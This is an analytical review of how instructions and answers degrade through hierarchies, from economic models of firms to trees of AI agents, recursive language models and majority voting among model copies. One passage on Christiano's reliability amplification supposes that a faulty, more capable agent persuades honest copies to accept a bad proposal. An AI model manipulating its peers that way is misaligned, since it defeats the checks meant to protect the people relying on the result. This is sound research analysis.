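One person would need about a million units of time to process about a million items (2^20), but half a million managers could finish in 21. Doubling both the items and the managers adds only one unit. On a single task, adding levels therefore saves a lot of time, but some delay remains however many managers the firm hires.

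A firm faces a harder problem because new information keeps arriving. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, found that delay makes a large organisation rely on older information, but its size lets it spread different risks and share information and costs. Adding managers doesn't always reduce delay in this setting, because a manager can't read current data while reading a subordinate's report. But Van Zandt and Radner concluded that delay doesn't inevitably make large organisations less efficient, since these organisations can adapt their decision rules to it.

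Van Zandt's related model, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, does limit the size of a hierarchy. In a large enough hierarchy, the top office contributes less than it costs to run, and the best hierarchy is smaller if the environment changes faster. This hardly matters for many questions in a decomposition tree. The answer to whether creatine affects cognition will be the same after 21 units of time as after one, so the only drawback of delay is the wait.

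Radner's managers never make mistakes, but Schulte and Grüner studied managers who do. These managers look for the best of several options by comparing two at a time, and each comparison has the same probability of eliminating the better one. (The economists Sah and Stiglitz had studied a different task, in which managers accept or reject projects.) Schulte and Grüner found that, in Radner's design, adding a level makes the decision both better and faster.

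With 16 options and a 10 per cent chance of error in each comparison, their formula gives one manager who works through all 16 a 46 per cent chance of ending up with the best option. The chance rises to 58 per cent with two managers, 64 per cent with four and 66 per cent with eight. A lone manager who picks up the best option early may have to judge it correctly 15 times in a row, whereas in the deepest tree the best option goes through only four comparisons.

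But this benefit comes from dividing a fixed task among more levels. If the task grows to 1,024 options, the best one must win ten comparisons even in the deepest tree. The probability of that is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, the same as for ten handoffs with a fidelity of 0.9. One person working through all 1,024 options would find the best one less than 1 per cent of the time, so the losses in a deep tree can be large and still be much smaller than the losses without one.

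### Hierarchies of knowledge

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed another reason for having layers. In his theory, production workers learn to handle the easiest or most common problems and pass the others up to specialists, which saves the cost of teaching everyone about rare problems. If each level can solve 80 per cent of the problems that reach it, then out of 1,000 problems, 200 go up to the second level, 40 go up to the third, and 8 remain unsolved. A deeper hierarchy solves more problems, but each problem passed up takes some of a specialist's time. *Knowledge-based hierarchies*, a 2015 review by Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, reports that the small empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

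The loss in this theory comes from unequal knowledge, and the hierarchy is the remedy. Hard problems move up the hierarchy, unlike in a decomposition tree, where the hard question starts at the top and easier ones go down. The hierarchy would also have no purpose if everyone knew the same things. It relies on people recognising the problems they can't solve, which the cost node in the transit example failed to do.

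### Losing control over time

All of these models are used to find the best structure, whereas van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate an honest boss and worker to see whether control lasts. In their simulation, all loss of control comes from garbled messages.

A simplified version without random noise shows why control usually collapsed. Let q be the quality of the boss's information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be the share of each message that survives garbling. The worker also provides some information that doesn't depend on the boss's request, such as routine reports, and r is its value. The quality of the boss's information in the next round is then

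c·(c·q^1.2 + r),

where the part in brackets can't exceed 1. Take c = 0.97 and r = 0.08, values chosen only for illustration. If q starts high, it settles at 0.97 and stays there. But if something pushes it below about 0.83, poor requests lead to poor answers and then to poorer requests, and q sinks to about 0.30. With an exponent of 1 instead of 1.2, q would recover from any setback. Garbling in the full simulation varies at random, so an unlucky run of messages can push the boss past the point of no return, which fits the sudden collapses that the researchers observed.

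The extra information matters more than their conclusion implies. In the simplified version, raising r from 0.08 to 0.10 removes the point of no return, and q recovers even with the exponent at 1.2. A modest flow of information that doesn't depend on the boss asking the right question may therefore be enough to prevent permanent collapse, at least while garbling stays near this level. This weakens their claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

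One boss and one worker are enough to produce the decay, so depth isn't its cause. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that it also occurs in groups without bosses, such as a partnership of lawyers who exchange information through a central office. Depth can still make it worse by adding links that might fail. The link between boss and worker lasted a hundred periods in two of their ten runs. If three links in a chain failed independently at that rate, all three would last that long less than 1 per cent of the time. However, a tree that answers one question and then disbands sends a request and an answer across each link only once, so it has little time to decay.

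The models compare as follows:

| Model | Source of loss | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | Message and limited attention | Limits size |
| Calvo and Wellisz | Motive | No limit if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching (disputed); possibly a limit if they can |
| McAfee and McMillan | Motive, through private information | Limits size |
| Keren and Levhari | Limited attention, through delay | Limits size under most reasonable conditions |
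| Qian | Motive and limited attention | No limit, but each increase in size adds less profit |
| Goubko and Mishin | Limited attention, at a price | Limits size if λε is above 1; otherwise there may be no limit |
| Radner | Limited attention, through delay | Speeds up a large task, but with a minimum delay that grows slowly |
| Schulte and Grüner | Node error | Improves the decision on a task of fixed size |
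| Garicano | Unequal knowledge | Solves more problems, at a cost in specialists' time |
| van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn | Message | Adds links that can fail, though one link is enough for control to collapse |

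## Mathematical models of how answer quality changes with depth

The economic models describe how much of an instruction reaches the bottom of a hierarchy. A question-answering tree must also pass answers back up, and the effect of a given loss on the final answer depends on how each parent combines its children's answers. The simplest trees to analyse have no redundancy and no checking.

### Averages, proofs and searches

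Suppose a city wants to know what share of 3,125 letters from residents supports transit design A. A tree with a span of 5 and a depth of 5 gives one letter to each leaf, and every parent averages the five figures it receives. If the fidelity α is 0.95 at each level and the depth is d, the share of the leaves' work that still serves the root's question is α^d = 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. If answers lose as much on the way up as instructions lose on the way down, the share is α^(2d), or 60 per cent.

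Total useful work still grows with depth. With losses in one direction, it is (αs)^d, which equals the work of 509 perfectly controlled leaves at depth 4 and 2,418 at depth 5. With losses in both directions, each extra level multiplies useful work by α²s, or about 4.5.

More useful work doesn't always give a more accurate average, though. Random misreadings tend to cancel out over thousands of letters, but errors from misunderstanding the question don't. Suppose 40 per cent of the letters support design A, but 23 per cent of the leaves look only for explicit praise of its route, which they find in 10 per cent of letters. The root gets an answer of about 33 per cent, and reading more letters in the same way won't bring it closer to 40.

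A mathematical proof is much less forgiving, because one false lemma can ruin it. If every node must be right and errors are independent, the probability of success is (1 − ε) raised to the number of nodes. A search for one sentence in a large archive is at the other extreme. Only the leaf that has the sentence and the nodes above it need to be right, provided that the other leaves correctly report nothing, or that their mistakes do no harm. The exponent is then d + 1. With a span of 5 and a node error of 0.1 per cent, the two rules give:

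| Depth | Nodes | Every node must be right | Only one path matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 156 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 781 | 46% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 3,906 | 2% | 99.4% |

A tree of depth 10 in which every node must be right has a 90 per cent chance of success only if its nodes make no more than one error in about 116 million answers. If only the nodes on one path must be right, one error in 105 answers gives the same chance.

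Most questions probably fall somewhere in between. If a wrong answer from m of a parent's five children would ruin its own answer, while the others hardly matter, then 1 + m + m² + … + m^d nodes must be right. At depth 5 and the same node error, the tree succeeds 94 per cent of the time with m = 2, 69 per cent with m = 3 and 26 per cent with m = 4. Depth and node error alone therefore predict very little about a tree until somebody knows how many of the subanswers can be wrong without doing damage. (A parent that takes the majority of several answers to the same question can do better still, but that requires redundancy.)

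These figures also assume that errors are independent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a proposal for a trust layer in networks of AI agents, gives a limit that doesn't need this assumption. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing. For the tree of depth 3, the sum is 15.6 per cent, close to the 14.5 per cent for independent errors. For the tree of depth 5, it is 390 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

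Correlated error can only improve on that worst case. If all 3,906 nodes always failed together, the tree would fail 0.1 per cent of the time, as often as a single node. Clustered errors therefore help a tree that needs every node to be right, although they make redundancy less effective.

### The same law for chains of AI agents

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the one-path formula to intent. A user instructs one AI agent, which instructs another, and each handoff preserves the user's intent with probability 1 − ε. The share lost after k handoffs is

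1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Darapaneni and colleagues assume that ε, the share of intent lost at each handoff, is 0.03. A chain then loses 14.1 per cent of the intent over five handoffs and 26.3 per cent over ten. Their ε corresponds to 1 − α here, not to node error, and their law is Williamson's with different symbols. They call the model conceptual and say that nobody has measured how such losses compound in real chains of agents.

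They also explain why intent is lost even though an artificial agent has no interests of its own. The user can't write down the whole objective, the agent may act on information that the user never sees and would have rejected, and the user sees the results but not the reasoning. They propose that no agent should pass on more authority than it received, which limits the damage a confused agent can do but leaves the 26.3 per cent unchanged.

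In a tree, the same loss affects many leaves at once. With ε = 0.03 and the 3,125 letters, about 440 leaves would on average be working on something other than what the root intended. A single misunderstanding at the first handoff would misdirect 625 leaves.

### When smaller questions are easier

So far ε has stayed the same at every depth, which leaves out the benefit of splitting a question. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* how large this benefit can be in principle. In their setup, a language model can call a copy of itself on a subtask. The copy works in a fresh context (the text a model can attend to at one time) and returns only its answer.

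They show that if each context holds S tokens, and S is at least the length of the input, such a system can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in S. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence would need an exponentially longer context. A single layer of recursion is enough to match the best possible method that keeps to one sequence, including methods that periodically summarise and discard earlier work, but exceeding that method takes deeper recursion.

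The theorem concerns what a tree could compute if no node made a mistake. The construction may also need exponential depth. On a single path through a million levels, an error rate of one in a million per node reduces the chance of success to 37 per cent.

To find the best depth for nodes that do make mistakes, it helps to measure loss as −ln(probability of being right), because losses then add up when every node must be right. Suppose that answering the whole question directly has a loss of L, and that loss is proportional to the size of a question raised to the power γ. A tree of depth d has s^d leaves, each with a question 1/s^d as large, so their total loss is

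L·s^((1−γ)d).

Each node that combines answers adds a loss c. If γ = 1, questions half as large are half as risky, but there are twice as many of them, so the leaves' total loss stays the same and the combining steps make the result worse. If γ is below 1, splitting also increases the leaves' total loss.

Splitting can help only if γ is above 1. Going from depth d to d + 1 is then worthwhile as long as

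L·s^((1−γ)d)·(1 − s^(1−γ)) > c·s^d.

The left side is the reduction in the leaves' loss, and the right side is the loss from s^d new combining nodes. As d rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so there is a best depth, which is greater than zero whenever the first split is worthwhile.

The best depth can be quite different if only one path matters, because the root answer then depends on getting just one small question right. The table below assumes a span of 5, a direct answer that is right 10 per cent of the time and a combining error of 1 per cent.

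| Depth | Every node must be right, γ = 2 | Every node must be right, γ = 1 | Only one path matters, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 62% | 9.9% | 62% |
| 2 | 86% | 9.4% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.004% | 95.0% |

In the first case, the best depth is 2, and adding two more levels lowers success from 86 to 21 per cent. In the second, the tree should not split the question. In the third, the best depth is 4, but one level more or less hardly matters.

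In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reach the same condition for language models that read long texts. They prove that if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with text length, while the loss per piece stays bounded, then splitting the text works better beyond some length. When they tested models on looking up a value in a long list, most models' accuracy dropped rapidly once the text exceeded tens of thousands of tokens, which fits the assumption about a single model's loss. The models date from 2024, so the lengths at which this happens have probably changed.

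The split system can be more accurate than the single model and still be unreliable. If each piece has a loss of 0.01, a text of 1,000 pieces has a total loss of 10, and the chance that everything is right is about 0.005 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish a loss that better nodes cannot remove. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a long list, and the list is split into 1, 2, 9 and 5, 6, 7. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its own part, the parent receives 2 and 6 and has lost the information it needs. The parent can give the right answer, 2, only if it asks each worker for its *two* smallest numbers. When each worker returned only one number, it did exactly what the parent asked, as the leaves did in the transit example.

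For a real task, γ has to be measured. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes one way to do this for tasks made of nested subgoals. The researchers record how often a single model call solves tasks with one layer of nesting, two layers and so on, then find the deepest nesting that one call handles at least 80 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent success rate would be too low for a task that needs many calls, since ten independent calls would all succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

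*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) presents a related model of reasoning within one language model. In this model, the best number of branches at each step is e^(D/2) and the best depth is (2/D)·ln N, where N is the size of the task and D is its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that determine the answer. With D = 4 and N = 1 million, the best tree has about seven branches at each step and about seven steps. The best depth grows only with the logarithm of N, but according to the paper, D is hard to estimate for real problems.

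### An accuracy bound for recursive language models

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, built a system called λ-RLM that answers questions about texts too long for a language model to read reliably in one go. A fixed program splits the text into k pieces, splits these again if they are still too long, and merges the results. The language model works on the leaves, and for some kinds of task it also does the merging. (The λ-calculus is a minimal formal language of functions, and the Y-combinator is a device in it that lets a function without a name call itself.)

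Roy and colleagues give a lower bound on the accuracy of the whole system,

A(τ)^(k^d) · A⊕^d.

Here k is the span, A(τ) is the model's accuracy on a leaf of length τ, and A⊕ is the probability that a combining step gives the right answer when all its inputs are right. The first factor requires all k^d leaves to be right. The proof gets the second factor by requiring "all d compositions" to be right, which counts one combining step per level.

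But every node above the leaves performs its own combining step, so there are (k^d − 1)/(k − 1) of them. The same paper uses this larger number when it calculates costs. If every node must be right and errors are independent, the second factor should be

A⊕^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

With a span of 5, a depth of 3 and A⊕ = 0.99, the printed factor is 97 per cent and the corrected one is 73 per cent. The printed version is valid if all the combining steps on a level succeed or fail together. The two versions agree if there is only one split or if A⊕ = 1, a reasonable assumption when ordinary code adds up counts.

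The correction matters more when a language model does the combining. When Roy and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, do this on a task that involves counting categories in a text of 131,000 tokens, the score fell by about a tenth, from 48.3 to 43.6. If that loss came from a single combining step, with A⊕ = 0.90, then over three levels with a span of 5 the printed formula would keep 74 per cent of the accuracy and the corrected one 4 per cent. This is only an illustration, because it uses one result on one task and treats a benchmark score as a probability.

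The paper also claims that the system's accuracy falls as a power of the text's length n, much more slowly than the exponential fall it assumes for a single model. This doesn't follow from the bound, because the number of leaves, k^d, is roughly n/τ, so A(τ)^(k^d) also falls exponentially with n. The power law comes from a different expression, (A(τ)·A⊕)^d, which counts one leaf and one combining step per level, much like the rule for a single path. With a leaf accuracy of 95 per cent, a span of 5 and a depth of 3, the leaves' contribution is 86 per cent by this second expression and 0.2 per cent if all 125 leaves must be right. The planning program uses the second expression to decide whether a plan meets its accuracy target.

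There is a further problem with the comparison. Roy and colleagues assume that a single call on a text of length n has accuracy A0·ρ^(n/K), where A0 is the best accuracy the model can reach, K is the length of its context window and ρ is at most 1. The logarithm of this expression falls in a straight line as n grows, so γ is effectively 1. Splitting the text into k^d equal pieces and requiring every piece to be right gives

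A0^(k^d) · ρ^(n/K),

which is never better than the single call. Xu and colleagues assume a faster decline, so on their account splitting can win. The two papers thus differ on the very assumption that decides whether depth is worth having.

λ-RLM did perform well in practice, partly because its test tasks are more forgiving than the bound. In a worked example, five leaves count the types of 1,000 questions, and the totals are 200 requests for descriptions and 240 for numbers. The system has to say which type is less common, so the leaves could misclassify quite a few questions without changing the answer. In another task the system looks for a single hidden item, which is close to the one-path rule.

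The researchers compared λ-RLM with direct reading and with an earlier recursive system in which the model writes its own code for splitting the text. They used nine models and four tasks. λ-RLM beat the earlier system in 29 of 36 comparisons. Average scores for the smallest Qwen model and the largest Llama model were:

| Model | Direct reading | Model writes its own code | λ-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
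| Qwen3-8B | 6.1% | 13.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 27.2% | 55.3% | 57.9% |

These are large gains over direct reading, but they aren't a test of deep trees. The worked example splits its text only once. The printed algorithm also has the model read directly any text that fits its context window, and five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, the upper limit for the counting task. Under that algorithm, those five should have scored about the same as with direct reading, but they scored 15 to 31 points higher.

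The results on span are mixed as well. Choosing the span at random between 2 and 100 cut Qwen3-8B's score on the counting task from 48.3 to 31.5. According to a theorem in the paper, a span of 2 needs the least computation, but the worked example uses 5, and the discussion of the random spans gives 2 as an example of too few pieces. The theorem minimises an upper limit on computation that includes an allowance for uneven splits. When the text divides evenly, the number of leaves is the same for any span k, and the computation needed for combining is proportional to k/(k − 1). A wider span therefore needs less computation.

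### How many findings reach the root

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) studies trees in which the leaves discover facts and every node above them writes a summary for its parent. A node with b children keeps each finding it receives with probability r(b). The yield is the expected number of findings that reach the root.

The critical condition in this model is

b·r(b) = 1.

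If every node with k inputs keeps each finding with probability 1/k, the final answer contains one finding on average, whatever the shape or size of the tree. For example, a single node that reads 100 findings keeps each with probability 1/100, so it keeps one on average. If ten nodes read ten findings each and pass their summaries to an eleventh, each finding has a 1/10 chance of surviving each of the two summaries, so an average of one of the 100 findings again reaches the final answer.

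As with Williamson's αs, adding a level with proportionally more leaves raises the total only if the product is above 1. The loss here affects findings passed up the tree, whereas in Williamson's model it affects instructions passed down. r(b) also falls as a node has more to read, while α is constant in Williamson's basic model.

For a tree with k tiers of summaries and N findings, Rong He assumes that r(b) = C·b^(−δ). With equal spans, b = N^(1/k), the yield is N·r(b)^k, which simplifies to

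C^k · N^(1−δ).

The penalty for crowding, N^(−δ), is the same for every k, because a deeper tree has less crowding at each node but more tiers where crowding occurs. C is the chance that a lone finding survives one summary, so it is at most 1. Each extra tier multiplies the yield by C, so a single node that reads everything gives the best yield. Setting δ = 0 and C = α turns the formula into (αs)^k, which is Williamson's formula for output.

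The same formula favours depth in Williamson's model and opposes it here because each new level gives Williamson's firm more workers, whereas the number of findings here is fixed and an extra tier only adds another summary. Depth can increase what a tree delivers if it brings in more work, but not if it only rearranges the same work.

Even the second half of that statement depends on the shape of r(b). Suppose a node keeps everything when it reads up to eight findings, and keeps a fraction r(b) = (b/8)^(−0.34) when it reads more. A single node with 64 findings would pass on about 32 of them, but two tiers with a span of 8 would pass on all 64. The paper allows for this exception and recommends the widest span that nodes can handle with almost no loss.

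Rong He estimated the constants from records of AI agents at work. In 600 research sessions, the chance that an agent ever used a source fell as the number of sources in its context rose, which gave δ = 0.34. The estimate of C came from 550 searches that each returned a single result. The agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57 per cent of the time.

A tier also requires one agent to brief another. In 1,012 annotated records of groups of agents, the estimated chance that a brief produced work in line with the request was μ = 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen went astray. This is the nearest thing in the model to a measured fidelity. With both losses included, the yield is

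C^k · μ^(k−1) · N^(1−δ),

and each extra tier keeps Cμ, or 54 per cent, of what would otherwise have reached the root. Out of 100 findings, about 12 would reach the root with one tier, six with two and three with three.

These constants are unreliable. The estimate of C counts an ignored search result as a loss even when the result was irrelevant, as the paper acknowledges. C also describes how an agent treats search results rather than a colleague's report. The estimate of μ comes mainly from one software framework, because the number of handoffs hardly varied in most of the others. In MetaGPT, where nearly every record had four handoffs, 63 per cent of the records contained a misalignment. A μ of 0.939 would predict 22 per cent, and the fit attributes the rest to a problem with MetaGPT unrelated to the number of handoffs.

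The paper's case for depth is that it protects the root's context, where errors stay for the whole task. If each item that the root reads has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a root that reads 100 findings has a 13 per cent chance of reading no errors. With two tiers it reads ten summaries, and the chance is 82 per cent. Weighing this against the lost yield gives a best number of tiers that satisfies

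e·N^(1/k)·ln N/k² = ln(1/(Cμ)),

where e is the error rate per item. The left side falls as k rises, so there is a single optimum. With a 2 per cent error rate it is two tiers for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and only nine for 10^16.

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If a summary is wrong whenever any of its findings is wrong, each of the ten summaries has an 82 per cent chance of being right, and all ten are right 13 per cent of the time. This is the same as without the extra tier, so depth doesn't help the root. The benefit depends on the middle nodes keeping errors out of their summaries, and the paper doesn't measure how often they do.

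The formula also implies that agents should delegate far more than they do in practice. By its calculation, two or more tiers would be best in 70 per cent of 7,244 recorded sessions with coding agents, but only 7.8 per cent of the sessions used a subagent. Rong He thinks the formula penalises errors at the root too heavily, because it counts any such error as total failure.

Cost is a better reason to add a second tier. A single agent's cost grew roughly as the 1.39th power of the number of rounds it worked, because it kept rereading its own context. By the paper's formulas, a budget that lets one agent gather 403 findings would let a two-tier system gather about 1,040, just enough to make up for the findings lost in the extra summary and the extra brief. Above that budget, two tiers deliver more, but the median session took in only 22 tool results with one of the two coding agents in the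 data and 40 with the other.

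## Mathematical results on redundancy and checking

A tree with a span of 5 and a depth of 3 has 156 nodes. If each node errs 1 per cent of the time and every node must be right, the tree succeeds only 21 per cent of the time. A computer carries out far more steps and rarely fails, because engineers can repeat a calculation and compare the results. Repetition and comparison can also work for a tree of questions, depending on how often nodes err, whether they err together and whether anyone can recognise a good answer.

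### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, while working on the ideas behind iterated amplification, Paul Christiano described how combining many copies of an agent can make the group more capable than any one copy but also makes it less reliable. If ten copies contribute to a decision, each fails 1 per cent of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the group fails almost 10 per cent of the time. If a new agent learns to imitate the group and the process repeats, the failure rate rises about tenfold each round. A failure rate of one in a billion would approach certainty after about nine rounds.

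Reliability amplification is meant to undo this. In Christiano's simplest version, three runs of the agent talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each run then approves any number of the proposals, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If each of three runs fails independently with probability ε, two or more fail together with a probability of about 3ε², or 0.03 per cent for ε = 1 per cent. Exactly one run fails about 3 per cent of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would pick the bad one in a third of these cases, which brings the failure rate back to about 1 per cent. Any improvement has to come from the two good runs recognising each other's proposals. If they always do, the failure rate falls to about 3ε². If they still end up with the bad proposal one time in ten, it falls only to about 0.3 per cent.

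If the vote always works, it can offset a tenfold increase in failures each round, as long as ε starts below about one in 300. If the vote only cuts failures to a third, the procedure must repeat it two or three times a round to offset the same increase. Christiano thought a constant-factor reduction was more likely, and he hoped the factor would be large.

He also listed conditions that ordinary fault-tolerant computing doesn't need. Correct copies of a calculation all return the same number, but a question about transit policy can have many good answers. In his example, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the runs with good answers can't recognise other good answers, they can't single out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. A task with several steps is harder because the runs must also agree on a plan that any of them could continue. If they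 adopt a plan that only one run understands, the others can't take over when that run fails.

The runs must also have similar abilities. A bad run that is much more capable than the other two could persuade them to accept its proposal, or tip the vote towards whichever good proposal is more likely to go wrong later. Finally, arguing about proposals leaves the runs less time to work on the question.

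Christiano modelled an agent that, whatever the question, tries to help with probability 1 − ε and doesn't with probability ε. Failures in this model are therefore random. But if some questions mislead almost every run, voting makes errors more likely, since three runs that are each wrong 70 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority 78 per cent of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

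### When the voters make mistakes too

Whoever counts the votes can also make a mistake. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1956) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that all sometimes fail. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) describes his machines as circuits of simple logic gates, or "organs", each with some chance of producing the wrong output.

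Suppose three independent components give a yes-or-no answer and each is wrong with probability x. Their majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. If the component that takes the majority reverses the result with probability ε, the error after the vote is

x' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

With ε = 1 per cent, an initial error of 10 per cent falls to 3.7 per cent after one vote, 1.4 per cent after two and 1.06 per cent after three, then settles near 1.03 per cent however many more votes follow. The error stops compounding, but it can't fall below ε because the last voter also errs at that rate. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each value on a bundle of wires instead of one, and Leverentz and Thomas report that enough redundancy can then drive the error to zero. If ε is above one in six, the error drifts towards 50 per cent despite the voting.

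The recursion describes repeated votes on a single answer. In a decomposition tree, a node combines several answers, so errors multiply before the next vote reduces them. If all s answers must be right, a node errs with probability

y = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − x)^s,

where x is now the error of each answer after voting. Suppose that the root and every node below it put each subquestion to three nodes and take the majority. The table gives the chance that the root is right with a span of 5, if ε applies both to answering a question and to counting a vote. It assumes yes-or-no answers, so that two wrong answers always agree.

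| Depth | ε = 0.1%, asked once | ε = 0.1%, asked three times | ε = 1%, asked once | ε = 1%, asked three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 99.3% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 99.3% | 21% | 80% |
| 4 | 46% | 99.3% | 0.04% | 56% |
| 5 | 2% | 99.3% | almost 0 | 7% |

Tripling stops the loss at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but at 1 per cent it only delays the collapse by a few levels. For a span of 5, the dividing line is about 0.3 per cent. Tripling doesn't help at depth 1, because a vote is as likely to go wrong as a single answer.

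Tripling also makes the tree much larger. Each of the three nodes with the same question asks each of its subquestions three times, so a tree of depth d has 3^d times as many leaves. At depth 5 there are 759,375 leaves instead of 3,125, and at depth 10 the factor is 59,049. Similarly, Gács (1986) writes that reliable computation with unreliable components "must use massive parallelism".

Two changes would let redundancy work with far less computation. If the answers are numbers or a plain yes or no, a short program can count votes with practically no errors. The nodes with the same question could also share one set of subanswers, each already settled by a vote, so that using three nodes per question would take three times as much computation at any depth. With ε = 1 per cent and five nodes per question, a tree of depth 5 would then succeed 96 per cent of the time, compared with almost never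 when each question goes to one node. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that another group used voting at every step to complete a million-step puzzle without an error.

Sharing subanswers works only if all five nodes would have split the question in the same way. This is true of a puzzle with fixed rules, but in HCH each copy decides for itself what to ask. Sharing also exposes every node to the same bad input. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) that replicating the last agent in a chain can't mask an error that all the replicas received from an earlier agent. If the cost node's manager had written "over ten years" into the question, a thousand cost nodes would have agreed on the wrong answer.

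Tunctürk and colleagues also tested a majority vote among three models of unequal ability, using the task of reading chemicals' official hazard statements from saved web pages. On substances with several statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, so it protected against the weak models but didn't improve on the best one. Voting carries a risk because two weak nodes can outvote a strong one, but the test covered only nine substances, too few to confidently rank the vote against the best model.

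### Recovering the root's message from the leaves

Voting repairs answers on their way up the tree. Probability theorists have studied a model that resembles Williamson's problem, the loss of instructions on their way down. The root holds one yes-or-no message, such as whether to compare costs over thirty years, and sends it to s children, each of which sends it to s more. At every handoff the message survives with probability λ, and otherwise a coin flip replaces it. The task is to infer the root's message from all the leaves.

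In a very deep tree, this person can do better than guess if

sλ² > 1.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) traces the condition to Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum, who published it in 1966. A rough argument shows why λ is squared. Each leaf agrees with the root slightly more often than chance, by an amount proportional to λ^d. Summed over s^d leaves, this gives a signal proportional to (sλ)^d. The random scatter in a count of s^d leaves is at least about s^(d/2). The signal outgrows the scatter only if λ√s > 1, which is equivalent to the condition sλ² > 1.

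If λ is the fidelity α, the condition is stricter than Williamson's requirement that αs exceed 1. With a span of 5, α must be above 0.45 instead of 0.2. A fidelity of 0.9 is well above this threshold. After a hundred handoffs at that fidelity, a message has only a 0.003 per cent chance of reaching a given leaf intact, yet all the leaves together still give some information about the root's message. The message can't be recovered with certainty, because a mistake at the first few handoffs affects a large part of the tree.

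The theorem helps little with a decomposition tree, because it needs many damaged copies of one message and the children normally receive different subquestions. In the transit example, one leaf was asked for construction costs and another for yearly maintenance. Neither question mentions a period, so comparing the leaves can't show whether the root question covered ten years or thirty.

The result would apply again if every node passed down the root question along with the subquestion, as in Ought's exercise for readers. But someone would still have to compare the copies of the root question. A leaf can't repair a garbled copy alone, and by the time the answers return to the root, the leaves have already done the wrong work.

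### Voters who fail on the same questions

So far, the nodes with the same question have failed independently. Copies of one person or model are unlikely to do so. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, note that language-model agents aren't independent voters, because they often share training data and biases. If each of n voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the share of voters who are right has a variance of

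p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With independent voters, the variance of the average vote falls towards zero as n grows. If the correlation between voters, ρ, is above zero, the variance falls only towards ρp(1 − p). *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) expresses this limit as an effective number of independent voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five, and a hundred voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones.

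However, a floor on the variance isn't always a floor on the error. Suppose each voter is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In one case, a quarter of the questions are hard and each voter independently gets them wrong 40 per cent of the time, while nobody gets the other questions wrong. The correlation is one third, but a large committee is almost always right, since about 60 per cent of its members are right even on the hard questions. In another case, the voters all give one voter's answer a third of the time and vote independently otherwise. The correlation is again one third, but a large committee is wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule that shared causes of error leave a permanent floor on the error only if they can push the voters below even odds of being right. Predicting how much redundancy will help therefore requires knowing how often most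 of the nodes are wrong together, which ρ alone doesn't determine.

Anchan and Sen use a model like the second case, in which the floor is ρε. If nodes err 5 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.2, unlimited redundancy reduces the error on each question to 1 per cent. In a tree with a span of 5 and a depth of 3 where every node must be right, this raises the chance of success from 0.03 per cent to 21 per cent, but the tree still usually fails. The shared-failure rate, q, replaces ε and compounds in the same way. For this tree to succeed 90 per cent of the time, q would have to be below about one in 1,500.

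The calculation assumes that shared failures on different questions are independent. If one blind spot causes failures on many questions at once, the tree does better than 21 per cent, as it does when the errors of single nodes cluster.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as the correlation between agents' errors approaches perfect, the accuracy of a committee of fixed size approaches that of a single agent, however many votes the committee requires. For agents that are right 80 per cent of the time, the paper calculates that typical correlations between open models from different families would leave between 21 and 90 per cent of the single-agent error, even with unlimited voters.

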